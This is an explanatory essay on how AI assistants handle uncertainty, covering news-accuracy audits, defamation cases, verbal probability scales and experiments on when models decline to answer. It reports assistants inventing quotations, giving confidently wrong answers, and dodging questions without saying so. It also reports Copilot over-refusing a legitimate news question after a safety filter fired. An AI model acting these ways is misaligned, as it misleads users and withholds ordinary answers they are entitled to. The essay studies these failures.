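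Some of the errors broke newsroom rules without changing the meaning. Asked about a strike by refuse collectors in Birmingham, Perplexity put quotation marks around a union leader's complaint that her members "cannot withstand drastic pay reductions". She had said that they "can't afford to have savage pay cuts". Without the quotation marks, this would have been a fair paraphrase.

In other answers, the assistant drew the wrong conclusion from missing evidence. For example, Perplexity found nothing on a Georgian broadcaster's website about whether Elon Musk had given a Nazi salute, and concluded that, according to the broadcaster, he had not.

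The broadcasters collected the answers between 24 May and 10 June 2025, when ChatGPT's free version ran on GPT-4o and Gemini's on 2.5 Flash, so the rates are weak evidence about current models. In the BBC's own tests, the share of answers with significant issues had already fallen from 51% in December 2024 to 37%, although the earlier round used paid versions of some products.

The EBU (2025) said it wanted to continue the research on a rolling basis. It also published a toolkit for developers that describes a good answer to a news question and lists the kinds of error to fix. In July 2026, however, it was still citing the October 2025 results, according to Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026).

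### A death toll that changes

"How many people died in the Myanmar earthquake?" was one of the hardest questions in the study. 47% of the answers had a significant issue other than sourcing, compared with 9% for a question about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup. The earthquake had struck on 28 March 2025, so the death toll was no longer changing quickly by the time of the test. But reports from every stage of the story were still online, and assistants often combined articles from different dates.

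Several assistants mentioned an early US Geological Survey estimate of 10,000 to 100,000 deaths, which came from a forecasting model immediately after the earthquake. Perplexity told the Italian broadcaster Rai that "these figures have not been officially confirmed". This caveat wrongly suggests that somebody had counted the dead and was waiting for approval. The Spanish broadcaster RTVE pointed out that the model gave a 35% probability that the toll would fall within this range.

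A careful reporter answering in early June 2025 might have written:

> Myanmar's military government had counted more than 3,700 earthquake deaths by late April. Journalists have had too little access to the worst-hit areas to check that figure, so the true number may be higher. Reports of 10,000 deaths or more come from a US forecast made just after the earthquake, not a count.

The answer gives the latest figure with its source and date, and explains why nobody has confirmed it. It also addresses the larger number, which the reader may have seen elsewhere. The reporter does not need to estimate how likely the government's count is to be right. An assistant with web search could write the same answer by comparing the dates of the reports and noting who issued each figure. The World Cup question does not need these details, because the number of host countries is settled.

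Dating an answer also partly makes up for an assistant's inability to reach users with corrections. A newspaper can print a correction where its readers will see it, but a user who closed the chat in April will not hear that the toll has risen. If the answer was dated, she at least knows it may be out of date.

### Fewer refusals, more answers

The assistants in the EBU study declined to answer only 17 of 3,113 questions, including local ones that some broadcasters added. That is a refusal rate of 0.5%, compared with 3% in the BBC's first round. One BBC journalist complained that Gemini filled gaps with explanation where a good reporter would have said "we don't know". When a Portuguese broadcaster asked Gemini why NASA astronauts had been stuck in space, it called this a misconception and suggested that the user might be thinking of science fiction films. Two astronauts had in fact spent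 nine months on the International Space Station after their spacecraft malfunctioned.

A refusal rate on its own is a poor measure of over-confidence, and examples of over-confident answers are better evidence. An assistant may refuse for reasons other than uncertainty, as when Copilot refused a Norwegian broadcaster's question about a doctor accused of abusing patients, apparently because the subject set off a safety filter, although the case was one of the biggest news stories in Norway. An assistant could also answer every question and still hedge properly.

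NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sources, tested ten leading chatbots in August 2024 and August 2025. According to its report *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025), the share of prompts that the chatbots did not answer fell from 31% to zero, while the share on which they repeated a false claim rose from 18% to 35%. NewsGuard links both trends to web search, which gave chatbots information about recent events but also exposed them to unreliable sites.

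NewsGuard sorts replies into false claims, non-responses and debunks, so the share of debunks must have risen too, from 51% to 65%. Whether the chatbots got better depends on L, the penalty for a false answer. If a debunk counts as a correct answer, the average score went from 0.51 − 0.18L to 0.65 − 0.35L. The chatbots of 2024 therefore score higher if L is above about 0.82, as it is when repeating a falsehood does at least as much harm as debunking one does good. But NewsGuard also reports a "fail rate" that counts non-responses as failures, and that rate would have fallen from 49% to 35%.

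Answering more often explains only part of the rise in false claims, because the false share of replies that took a position also rose, from 26% to 35%. The monthly results are erratic, however. The fail rate was 40% in June 2025 and 25% in July, according to NewsGuard's *July 2025 — AI False Claim Monitor* (2025). NewsGuard tests ten false claims, each with a neutral question, a leading question that assumes the claim is true, and a malicious prompt designed to get around the chatbot's safeguards (Euronews, 2025). Because these prompts are meant to be difficult, the results don't measure how often people get false answers to everyday questions.

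### Newer tests

For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, the first report of its 2026 benchmark, the British fact-checking charity Full Fact asked leading AI models the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks. The questions ranged from simple facts to contested civic subjects such as voter ID and support for asylum seekers. Full Fact scored the answers on factuality, transparency (which includes communicating uncertainty and citing good sources), timeliness, consistency and civic responsibility.

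The models answered many of the questions accurately, and none repeated the central falsehoods behind the more sensitive civic questions. They did worse with rules that had changed or that differ within the United Kingdom. Some presented an outdated policy or figure as current, and several described a rule from one of the UK's four nations as if it applied in all of them. The models also attributed claims to sources inconsistently, and in a handful of cases a model gave inconsistent answers to the same question.

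Both main errors come from leaving out a qualification. "You need photo ID to vote" may be right for one election and wrong for another, so a reporter would name the place and the election. Adding "probably" would help the voter little, because the doubt disappears once the assistant knows where she lives. Repeating the test daily also exposed a problem that a single test would miss. If a model is wrong on Sunday and right on Monday, Sunday's user has no reason to ask again.

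The good result on civic questions does not extend to newly invented stories. Full Fact (2026) reported in August that several models gave misinformation about fake content circulating online, both before and after its fact checks appeared. A false story may be the only account online for a day or two, and NewsGuard (2025) found the same pattern in its June 2025 audit, when false claims spread faster than accurate reporting. During that time, even a diligent assistant may find five sites that repeat the story and none that dispute it. It would do better to say that it has found no confirmation from anyone in a position to know.

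Another test from August 2026 was more favourable to chatbots. The American broadcaster NPR worked with NewsGuard to put 30 questions based on Russian, Chinese and Iranian propaganda to six chatbots and four search engines. One question, described in Abu-Fadel's *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds* (2026), was why Ukraine had bombed a monastery in Kyiv that Russia had in fact shelled. Huo's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) reports that the chatbots left false narratives unchallenged less often than the search engines did, and that the AI summaries above search results did worse than the chatbots.

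NPR judged search engines and chatbots by slightly different standards. A search engine failed when the relevant links on its first page offered only false information, while a chatbot failed when its own answer left the falsehood unchallenged. But NPR did compare chatbots with something people would otherwise use, which the EBU study did not.

### Whether broadcasters can judge their competitors

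The broadcasters in the EBU study have an interest in the result. Assistants compete with them for audiences, and the parent company of two participants, CBC and Radio-Canada, is among the Canadian media groups suing OpenAI over copyright. The EBU also wants regulators to act on AI and news, and in July 2026 it cited the 45% figure while calling for rules that recognise public broadcasters as "anchors of trust".

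The study's design gives only partial protection against bias. The journalists didn't know which assistant had written an answer, so they could not easily favour one company over another. But they knew that a machine had written every answer. Each broadcaster was also responsible for checking its own ratings. The share of answers with significant issues ranged from 26% at one broadcaster to 67% at another. Assistants may well be worse in some languages, but some journalists were probably also stricter than others.

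The study also lacks a human baseline. For *Accuracy Matters* (2005), the journalism researcher Scott Maier asked people mentioned in stories from 14 American newspapers to check those stories for errors, and they found some in 61% of them. That figure includes trivial errors and disagreements, so it isn't comparable to the 45% for assistants, but it suggests that journalists' work would not have scored perfectly. A fairer test would mix in answers written by reporters and hide who wrote what, as Vals AI did when it compared legal research tools with lawyers.

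Findings about context and editorialisation are more exposed to bias than others because they depend much more on the journalist's taste. The Dutch broadcaster NOS objected to ChatGPT's phrase "positive steps in the fight against climate change" because "positive" expresses a value, but many readers would see nothing wrong with it. In contrast, anyone can check whether a link works, whether a quotation matches its source, or whether Francis was still Pope in late May 2025, as three of the answers claimed.

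The broadcasters have also published results that don't suit them. The BBC reported that assistants had improved between its two rounds, and NPR, which took part in the EBU study, later found that chatbots handled propaganda better than search engines did. The broadcasters' stake in the results is a good reason to be cautious about the size of the 45% figure, but it does not account for the invented quotations.

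### Where defamation law draws the line

Defamation law limits what anyone may publish about a person, regardless of a newsroom's own rules. In the United States, someone who sues over a false and damaging statement must usually prove that the publisher was at fault. A private person must generally show at least negligence, while a public figure must show that the publisher knew the statement was false or seriously doubted it. Naming the source is a weak defence, because the person defamed can usually sue a publisher for repeating someone else's libel. Reuters reminds its journalists that the agency remains liable even when it attributes a statement to its source.

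*Walters v. OpenAI* (2025) raised the question of whether warnings protect a chatbot's developer. In 2023, the journalist Frederick Riehl asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit brought by a gun-rights group. ChatGPT told him the suit accused Mark Walters, a radio host, of embezzling the group's money. The suit had nothing to do with Walters. Riehl soon found out the accusation was false and never published it, but Walters sued OpenAI in Georgia.

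In May 2025, the court ruled for OpenAI without a trial. It held that a reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken the accusation as fact. OpenAI warned users that ChatGPT could be wrong, Riehl had received a message from ChatGPT that it couldn't open his link, and he knew from experience that its answers could be fabricated. The court also found no evidence that OpenAI had been negligent, let alone of the greater fault that a public figure must prove. Walters had suffered no harm, since the only person who saw the accusation did not believe it.

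The ruling does not establish that a warning is always enough. OpenAI could have won on the other grounds alone, and a case in which an employer believed such an accusation and withdrew a job offer would be much harder. A Georgia trial court's decisions also don't bind courts elsewhere. In September 2025, a court in Hamburg took a stricter approach and provisionally barred xAI from spreading its chatbot Grok's false claim that taxpayers fund the campaign group Campact.

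The notice that an assistant "can make mistakes" may do little for the reader, even when it protects the company in court. The same notice appears under correct and invented answers, so it doesn't help her choose which sentences to check. Marketplace's rule would have been more useful in Riehl's case. A reporter who follows it waits for the court filing and reads it before repeating an accusation, and the filing in this case did not mention Walters. ChatGPT could not open the document, so it should have declined to summarise it.

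## Fixed vocabularies for expressing likelihood

A word such as "probably" can show how doubtful a particular sentence is, unlike a general notice that an assistant can make mistakes. This works only if the writer and the reader take the word to mean roughly the same thing. Intelligence analysts and climate scientists have both tried to ensure this by assigning probabilities to a short list of words.

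### Sherman Kent's odds

In March 1951, American intelligence agencies warned in a joint estimate that an attack on Yugoslavia by the Soviet Union's satellites that year was a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, who had worked on the estimate, recalls in *Words of Estimative Probability* that a State Department official asked him what odds the phrase stood for. Kent said about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack, which jolted the official, because he and his staff had taken the phrase to mean much lower odds. Kent then asked the colleagues who had approved the wording with him, and their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

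Kent and a colleague, Max Foster, drew up a chart. They first listed eleven phrases and gave each one odds, but the distinctions were finer than the evidence could support. Their second version started from the numbers and had five levels:

- **Almost certain:** 93%, give or take about 6 points
- **Probable:** 75%, give or take about 12
- **Chances about even:** 50%, give or take about 10
- **Probably not:** 30%, give or take about 10
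- **Almost certainly not:** 7%, give or take about 5

Kent reserved "possible" for events whose odds nobody could estimate, and he thought analysts should never strengthen it with an adjective such as "serious". Colleagues he called the "poets" objected that such definitions gave language a bogus precision. He admitted that many readers would miss the intended meaning however carefully analysts chose their words, and he gave up trying to get the chart printed in every estimate.

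An article published by the CIA describes a 1976 trial in which the Defense Intelligence Agency used percentages to express likelihood in two of its main product lines. According to the National Intelligence University, the mistaken 2002 estimate of Iraq's weapons contained statements of confidence that it did not explain. In 2004, Congress ordered reviews of how well intelligence reports express uncertainty, and Intelligence Community Directive 203 turned that order into rules for analysts in 2007.

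### Two scales

The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) issued the directive's current text, *Analytic Standards*, in 2015. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, created the climate scale. *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010) defines the scale's terms.

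| Directive 203 | Probability | Climate panel | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost certain | 95–99% | Virtually certain | 99–100% |
| Very likely | 80–95% | Very likely | 90–100% |
| Likely | 55–80% | Likely | 66–100% |
| Roughly even chance | 45–55% | About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 20–45% | Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 5–20% | Very unlikely | 0–10% |
| Almost no chance | 1–5% | Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |

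The directive's ranges meet end to end, while the panel's overlap, so an event that is virtually certain on the panel's scale also counts as likely. The two scales also define some of the same words differently, so an event with a probability of 85% is "very likely" to an intelligence analyst but only "likely" to a climate scientist.

Both documents also try to prevent evasive hedging. The directive tells analysts not to avoid difficult judgments just to reduce the risk of being wrong. The panel's guidance allows a finding to be stated as plain fact if the evidence is overwhelming, and it forbids using "about as likely as not" to mean "we don't know". An assistant that answers "50–50" to a question it knows nothing about breaks that last rule.

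### Likelihood and confidence

The words in the table express likelihood, meaning how probable an event is. Both professions rate confidence, meaning how good the basis for the judgment is, separately. The four combinations might read like this for a river:

| Likelihood | Confidence | Sentence |
|---|---|---|
| High | High | The river will very likely flood next spring, as it did in 46 of the past 50 years. |
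| High | Low | The river will very likely flood next spring, going by what one villager remembers. |
| Low | High | The river is very unlikely to flood next spring, as it did so in only 3 of the past 50 years. |
| Low | Low | The river is very unlikely to flood next spring, since one villager can't recall a flood. |

Someone who had to bet today might give the first two sentences the same odds. But an afternoon in the archives could show that the villager's account is wrong, so a council deciding whether to build a flood wall should have someone check the records first.

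Climate scientists and intelligence analysts handle weak evidence differently. Scientists writing for the IPCC judge confidence from the quality of the evidence and how well it agrees. The IPCC's *Comparison of AR4 and AR5 Approaches* (2017) explains that they should assign a likelihood only when confidence is high or very high. With only one villager's word to go on, they would therefore report limited evidence rather than write "very likely". Intelligence analysts may give a likelihood on weak evidence, but the directive they follow forbids them to put it in the same sentence as a confidence level. A hurried reader of "we have high confidence that an attack is unlikely" might come away thinking an attack is likely.

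Authors don't always keep confidence and likelihood separate. Janzwood, in *Confident, likely, or both?*, notes criticism that IPCC authors applied the panel's framework inconsistently and that the differences between its scales remain unclear. In medicine, GRADE's wording rules use "probably" to express the certainty of the evidence. An assistant that followed GRADE on drugs and Directive 203 on elections would therefore use "probably" for the certainty of the evidence in one answer and the likelihood of an event in the other.

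### How readers take the words

Defining a word does not make readers adopt the definition. *Legal Standards By The Numbers* describes a 2012 experiment in which David Budescu and colleagues asked 556 people what the panel's terms meant. The panel uses "very likely" for probabilities above 90%, but the respondents put it at roughly 65% to 75%. Someone who takes the term to mean 70% sees a 30% chance that the event will not happen, at least three times the chance the scientists meant. Readers came closest to the intended meaning when the number appeared with the word.

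A much larger study, *Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports* (Budescu, 2016), confirmed both results with almost 11,000 responses from 25 samples in 17 languages. In every sample, people read the terms as closer to 50% than the IPCC intended. Printing the numerical range beside each term brought readers' interpretations closer to the intended meanings and made them more alike across languages. Budescu recommends always printing the range and redefining the terms to fit ordinary usage. New ranges that he and his colleagues derived from American usage matched about 40% of British and Australian readers' interpretations, compared with 26% for the IPCC's ranges.

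The position of the number matters too. For *Verbal probabilities* (2019), Wintle, Fraser and colleagues showed 924 volunteers eight sentences from American intelligence reports and asked what range of probabilities the writers had in mind. They scored each answer by its overlap with the range in Directive 203. If a reader took "very unlikely" to mean 1–15% and the directive says 5–20%, the two ranges share 10 of the 19 percentage points they cover together, an overlap of 53%. The average overlap was 32% with no guidance and 66% with the numbers in brackets after the word. Neither a link to a table nor a pop-up note helped substantially. In Budescu's earlier experiment, participants opened a linked table only about one time in eight, so a glossary on an assistant's help page would probably not help users much.

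Even 66% is low for readers who had the numerical range in front of them. Some presumably saw "80–95%" and adjusted it to fit what they already believed. A term can also mislead even when it is defined. Kent noticed that calling a 30% chance of something serious "unlikely" sounds more dismissive than the writer intends, and *Negative verbal probabilities undermine communication of climate science* (Juanchich, Teigen and colleagues, 2025) examined such terms in six experiments. An assistant describing a 30% risk of a bad reaction to a drug would do better to write "about a 30% chance" than "unlikely".

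### What a language model's hedge is worth

Language models learned words for likelihood from people but do not use them in quite the same way. *An Evaluation of Estimative Uncertainty in Large Language Models* (Tang, Shen and Kejriwal, 2024) found that GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, assigned 12 of 17 expressions different probabilities than a human sample did, though it agreed with people on "almost certain".

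That test concerned how a model interprets the words, but a user needs to know how often the model is right when it writes them. In *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026) gathered human ratings for 115 expressions, with an average of 336 ratings each. They then had GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3.1 answer test questions using such expressions, and checked whether the human ratings predicted which answers were right. The ratings predicted this better than chance in seven of eight combinations of model and question set, and worse than chance for GPT-4o on school mathematics problems.

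Duan and colleagues also gave each model's hedges new numerical values, chosen to best predict which of its answers were correct. With these values, the hedges in a single response predicted errors about as well as methods that ask the model the same question several times. Models' hedges therefore contain information that an ordinary reader would miss. For example, models often write "possible" where an equally confident person would use a stronger word.

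A developer could use such values to translate a model's hedges for readers, but only if each word keeps its meaning across subjects. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, tested this with 13 models and 11 question sets. To estimate a model's internal confidence in a sentence, they asked the model the same question several more times and counted how many of the new answers did not contradict the sentence. They then averaged these figures for each hedge.

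For GPT-5, the averages differed from the model's confidence in new sentences by 11 percentage points within one question set and by 26 points when applied to another. Gemini 3.1 Pro's differences were smaller, at 8 and 12 points, but it used its various hedges at nearly the same level of confidence, so readers could learn little from which one it chose. Most models ranked their expressions in a similar order across subjects, but much of that consistency came from the contrast between hedged and unhedged sentences. Without the unhedged sentences, the rank correlation for the open model Qwen3-32B fell from 0.88 to 0.27. A model can also be internally confident and wrong, since it can repeat the same mistake every time.

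Asking a model directly how sure it is also has limits. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (Kumaran, Daw and colleagues, 2026), four models rated their own answers on a ten-step verbal scale from "no chance" to "almost certain". The ratings helped to predict which questions the models would later decline, but they separated right answers from wrong ones less well than the probabilities the models assigned to the answers. A developer with access to those probabilities should use them to choose the hedge.

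*Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) cites a finding that models are less likely to explain probabilities when the scenario is severe or the user sounds anxious, which may be when an explanation matters most.

### Length, citations and trust

The length of an explanation, as well as its hedging, affects how much users trust an answer. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024), 301 Americans read models' answers to exam and trivia questions, with explanations, and estimated the chance that each answer was right. They overestimated that chance when they read the models' ordinary explanations. The researchers then varied the explanations, using three levels of certainty and three lengths. Longer explanations raised people's confidence even when the answers were no more accurate. When the wording matched the probability the model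 assigned to its answer, people overestimated less and got better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

The researchers tested early models (GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and a small version of GPT-4o) and chose questions that the models answered with only 50% to 63% accuracy. Users of a current assistant may therefore overestimate it by less. But the effect of length comes from readers, so better models don't remove it.

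Citations can mislead in a similar way. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) refers to experiments in which citations raised trust even when the cited source gave weak support. In *Trust Me on This* (2026), researchers showed people pairs of answers, one objectively better than the other, and people did not always trust the better one more. An assistant that hedges a claim and then adds four paragraphs and six links may undo the effect of the hedge.

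### A hedging rule for an assistant

A rule for expressing likelihood would have to specify the word, the number it stands for and the basis for the estimate. The word should come from a short published list, and each claim should have only one hedge. Kent pointed out that if "we believe" and "likely" each mean 75%, "we believe it is likely" should mean about 56%, which is 75% of 75%. According to research that Duan and colleagues cite, readers tend to average the two instead, so they would still take the phrase to mean 75%.

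The assistant should put a number next to the likelihood word, using a range if a single figure would look too exact. The number should be based on how often the model has been right on similar questions, since Liu and Cohan's results suggest that a figure measured on trivia may not hold for medicine. The assistant should state the basis for its answer in a separate sentence. In the yew berry example at the start, where the assistant is right seven times in ten, the answer might be: "The red flesh is probably not poisonous (55–80%). I am answering from memory and have not checked a source." If the developer has no record of the model's accuracy on that kind of question, the assistant should leave out the number and say what evidence it has.

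The main objection is that constant hedging teaches users to ignore it. Kent also warned that a string of trivial "possibles" would make readers less alert to the one that mattered. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) cites a study in which hedging made users less confident and less willing to accept answers, but no more accurate. The hedges put users off good and bad answers alike. This is a different failure from users learning to ignore hedges, but either would make hedging useless.

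The remedy is to hedge selectively. Suppose an assistant gives 1,000 answers and 100 are wrong. If it writes "probably" in all of them, a user who takes the word seriously must check all 1,000, and most users will soon check none. If it hedges only 200 answers, and 80 of those are wrong, the user can find 80 errors by checking 200 answers. The other 20 errors are among the 800 unhedged answers, where the user has less reason to look for them.

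## Telling a model what an error costs

An assistant that hedges or declines selectively needs a cut-off, and the most direct way to set one is in the prompt. For example, the developer of a pharmacy chatbot could tell the model that a wrong answer loses nine times as many points as a correct one earns. In tests by several teams, large models partly followed this kind of instruction, while small models hardly followed it at all.

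### The open rubric

Kalai and colleagues compare their open rubrics to school exams, where students guess more freely if they know that wrong answers aren't penalized. Each question ends with its own scoring rule. For a threshold of 0.75, the rule is "Abstain if probability of being correct is < 75%", followed by a sentence explaining that abstaining earns 75% of the credit for a correct answer. For a threshold of zero, the rule is "Never abstain. Make your best guess if unsure." Dongsun Moon's *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026) reuses both wordings on smaller models.

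Subtracting the threshold t from every score and dividing by 1 − t turns this reward for declining into the equivalent penalty for errors. At t = 0.75, a correct answer still scores 1, declining goes from 0.75 to 0, and an error goes from 0 to −3. Kalai and colleagues chose rewards because they are simpler to understand. A small test with penalties gave similar results.

### Four frontier models

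In February 2026, the team asked Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 the 4,326 short factual questions in SimpleQA, first with no rule and then with thresholds of 0, 0.5, 0.75 and 0.9. All four models declined to answer more often as the threshold rose. The table gives each model's average score per question on the penalty scale, where declining every question scores zero. Moon reprints the figures for the two highest thresholds.

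| Model | Threshold 0 | Threshold 0.5 | Threshold 0.75 | Threshold 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 | 0.46 | −0.05 | −1.50 |
| GPT-5 | 0.50 | 0.18 | −0.31 | −1.34 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 | 0.22 | −0.17 | −1.19 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.46 | 0.14 | −0.20 | −1.01 |

At the 0.75 and 0.9 thresholds, every model would have scored higher by declining every question. A wrong answer loses nine points at 0.9, so Gemini's score of −1.50 means that it got at least one question in six wrong after being told to answer only if it was 90% sure. Gemini had the best score at the other three thresholds and the worst at this one, which suggests that knowing a lot does not make a model good at judging when to decline.

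A model could get these scores by ignoring the threshold or by applying it faithfully to an inflated estimate of its own accuracy.

Stating the rule did help, though. When the researchers deducted one point for each error on the plain questions, GPT-5 averaged 0.05 and Grok 4 averaged 0.02. When the prompt stated that penalty, they averaged 0.18 and 0.22. A smaller model, GPT-5-mini, reacted even more strongly to the instruction never to decline. Without a rule, it declined 63% of the questions, answered 16% correctly and got 21% wrong. Under the instruction, it declined under 2%, answered 22% correctly and got 77% wrong. Roughly nine in ten of the extra answers were wrong, so the model had been right to decline most of those questions.

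The experiment mainly tested whether open rubrics would encourage developers to adopt a consistency check as a safeguard against false answers. In this check, the model answers the question twice and gives its first answer if it judges that the two agree. Otherwise it declines to answer. On plain questions scored for accuracy alone, the check lowered every model's score. Gemini fell from 71% correct to 61%, although it also made fewer errors. A developer who wanted to top a leaderboard would therefore leave the check out.

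With the rule stated, the check raised every model's score at every threshold. At 0.5, for example, Gemini rose from 0.46 to 0.55 and GPT-5 from 0.18 to 0.30. The result at a threshold of zero is less informative because the researchers changed the procedure there. Since the model must always answer at that threshold, it picked the better of its two answers when they disagreed instead of declining. The check also requires a developer to pay for three model calls per question.

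Newer models have replaced all four, so the scores are a poor guide to what current assistants would do. The researchers also used default settings and did not design the experiment to rank the companies.

### Declining often without following the rule

All four models declined more as the threshold rose, but the rate of declining is not a good measure of obedience, as a small example shows. Suppose a model's best answers to ten questions have a 95% chance of being right for two of them, 80% for two more, and 70%, 60%, 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% for the rest. The table gives the expected total under Kalai and colleagues' reward rule, where a correct answer earns 1, an error earns 0 and declining earns the threshold.

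| Behaviour | Answers given at 0.5 | Score at 0.5 | Answers given at 0.9 | Score at 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Declines everything | 0 | 5.0 | 0 | 9.0 |
| Follows the rule | 6 | 6.8 | 2 | 9.1 |
| Always answers only the two 95% questions | 2 | 5.9 | 2 | 9.1 |
| Always answers only the 70% and 60% questions | 2 | 5.3 | 2 | 8.5 |

The models in the last two rows decline eight out of ten questions regardless of the threshold in the prompt. One gets a perfect result at 0.9 by coincidence, so a tester who tried only that threshold would conclude that it follows the rule. At 0.5, it withholds four answers that were worth giving. The other model declines just as often but picks the wrong questions to answer, and at 0.9 it does worse than a model that declines every question.

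Moon reports a real case much like the last row. OLMo 3, an open model with 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), declined 88% of 200 SimpleQA-style questions at a threshold of 0.75. It answered the other 24 and got them all wrong.

### One line in the prompt against the threshold

Moon, an independent researcher, tried to separate declining to answer from obedience. The main tests used four small open models, OLMo 3, OLMo 2, Tulu 3 and SmolLM3, with 3 to 8 billion parameters each. Moon tested three checkpoints, or saved versions, of each model, taken from successive stages of the training that turns a raw language model into an assistant. The questions came from two trivia collections, TriviaQA and PopQA.

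On 500 of the questions, Moon independently varied the threshold in Kalai and colleagues' rule and whether the prompt included the added line "Reply with only your answer, or with 'I abstain'." The table shows the average share of questions that the 12 checkpoints declined to answer.

| Prompt | No threshold | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the "I abstain" line | 4% | 24% | 20% | 19% |
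| With the "I abstain" line | 54% | 93% | 91% | 92% |

At a threshold of 0.75, the added line raised the rate of declining from 20% to 91%. With the line, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 lowered the rate by 0.8 percentage points. Without the line, the same change lowered it by 5.5 points, although the rule requires more declining at a higher threshold.

Other changes in wording mattered more than the threshold's value. At a threshold of 0.75, the model declined to answer 35% of the time under one paraphrase of the rule and 10% under another. When the prompt only permitted it to say "I don't know" and gave no threshold, it declined 55% of the time.

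Low confidence could explain the flat rate in the bottom row. A model that assigns nearly all of its answers less than a 50% chance of being right should decline them at 0.5 and at every higher threshold. The final version of OLMo 3 declined 483 of the 500 questions in a way that fits such low confidence, and when it had to answer those questions, it was right only 32% of the time. Its rate of 93% also had little room to rise. But Moon tested four other models that had more room. Their rates with the added line ranged from 38% to 66%, and rose by at most 3.4 points.

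The results without the line are harder to excuse. A model that declines a question at a threshold of 0.5 but answers it at 0.75 can't be following the rule, unless the number in the prompt changed its confidence in the answer. Moon checked each question across five thresholds and found such reversals on an average of 13.5% of questions, and on 40% for the final version of OLMo 3. At a threshold of 0.75, all 12 checkpoints also scored lower than they would have by declining every question.

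Anyone repeating such a test needs to decide what counts as declining. Moon used another language model to judge each reply. A simple program that searched the first sentence for phrases such as "I don't know" found almost no declining in three of the four model families, because their replies avoided the question without saying so. Such replies are also bad for users, who can't tell that their question hasn't been answered.

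### Giving the model its own odds

Perhaps the small models could apply the rule but could not estimate how likely they were to be right. Moon tested this by supplying the probability. The prompt gave a question, the model's own answer, a stated probability that the answer was correct, and the scoring rule. The model then chose whether to give the answer or decline. If the stated probability was 80%, for example, it should give the answer when the threshold was 0.5 and decline when it was 0.9.

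Moon measured how far the probability of giving the answer fell between those two thresholds, and subtracted the change in cases where the rule gives the same choice at both. A model that followed the rule exactly would score 1, and one that ignored the threshold would score 0. The 12 checkpoints averaged 0.037. The measure is demanding, since a model that moved in the right direction only gradually might score 0.22. The checkpoints still fell far short of that.

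Part of the problem is that Tulu 3 and SmolLM3 relied about as much on their own assessment of the answer as on the stated probability. When Moon removed the question and answer and left only the numbers, the average rose to 0.18, and one version of Tulu 3 reached 0.51. These models can do some of the comparison with numbers alone, but mostly fail to do it when given a real answer.

Two somewhat larger models, Qwen3-14B and Phi-4, did better on this test, scoring 0.46 and 0.31. But when they had to decide about their own answers, with the "I abstain" line in the prompt, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 increased the rate at which they declined by only about three points. A developer who checked only whether a model can apply a stated probability would therefore learn little about how it behaves with users.

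### Larger models and other payoffs

Kumaran and colleagues found that bigger models followed instructions about when to answer more closely. They turned 1,000 SimpleQA questions into multiple-choice questions with four answers and a fifth option to decline. The instruction told the model to estimate its chance of being right, without stating it, and to answer only if the estimate was above a threshold, which they varied from 0 to 100% in ten-point steps. GPT-4o declined more often as the threshold rose, and its confidence and the threshold affected its choices about equally.

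GPT-4o still misjudged the cut-off. A model that followed the rule would be equally likely to answer or decline when its confidence matched the threshold. The fitted threshold at which GPT-4o was equally likely to do either was roughly 1.8 times its confidence minus 98, both in percent, so at 80% confidence it declined half the time under a threshold of only 46%. According to Moon, it declined 47% of the questions at a threshold of 10%. A blind guess among four options is right 25% of the time, so it had no reason to decline any.

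GPT-4o therefore declined too often on these questions, while the four frontier models in the *Nature* experiment answered too often at high thresholds. The tests differ in several ways, including the explicit fifth option, which may encourage declining much as Moon's added line did. Each model also had its own bias. For DeepSeek's model, a one-point rise in confidence offset about a one-point rise in the threshold, as the rule requires, but for Gemma 3 it offset a rise of only two-thirds of a point.

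Gemma's behavior also depended heavily on the wording of the instruction. Under the instruction that worked for GPT-4o, it declined fewer than 5% of the questions at every threshold below 80%. The researchers generated 20 paraphrases and used the one under which Gemma always declined at a threshold of 100%. That was reasonable for studying how the model makes decisions, but Gemma's results show only what it does under a hand-picked prompt.

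The same team showed that declining depends on something inside the model that works like confidence. They found a pattern in Gemma's internal activity that differed between high-confidence and low-confidence answers, and added or subtracted it while the model worked. With the prompt unchanged, the model declined 66.5% of the time when they lowered this confidence and 7% when they raised it. So the models in these studies do have such a signal, but a number in the prompt has an unreliable effect on how they use it.

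A different form of instruction lists a payoff for every outcome. Zong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *I-CALM*, told GPT-5 mini that a correct answer earned 1 point, a wrong one lost 1 and declining earned 0.4. If a correct answer earns a, an error costs b and declining earns d, answering is better when

pa − (1 − p)b > d, which rearranges to p > (b + d)/(a + b)

The standard payoffs therefore set a threshold of 0.7. The researchers also tried extreme values, which make it easy to work out what a model that followed the instructions would have done. The last column is approximate because some of its figures are calculated from the paper's reported error rates.

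| Correct | Wrong | Declining | Threshold these payoffs imply | Questions answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | −1 | +0.4 | 0.7 | about 68% |
| +100 | −1 | +0.4 | 0.01 | about 75% |
| +1 | −100 | +0.4 | 0.99 | about 69% |
| +1 | −1 | +40 | Never answer | about 43% |

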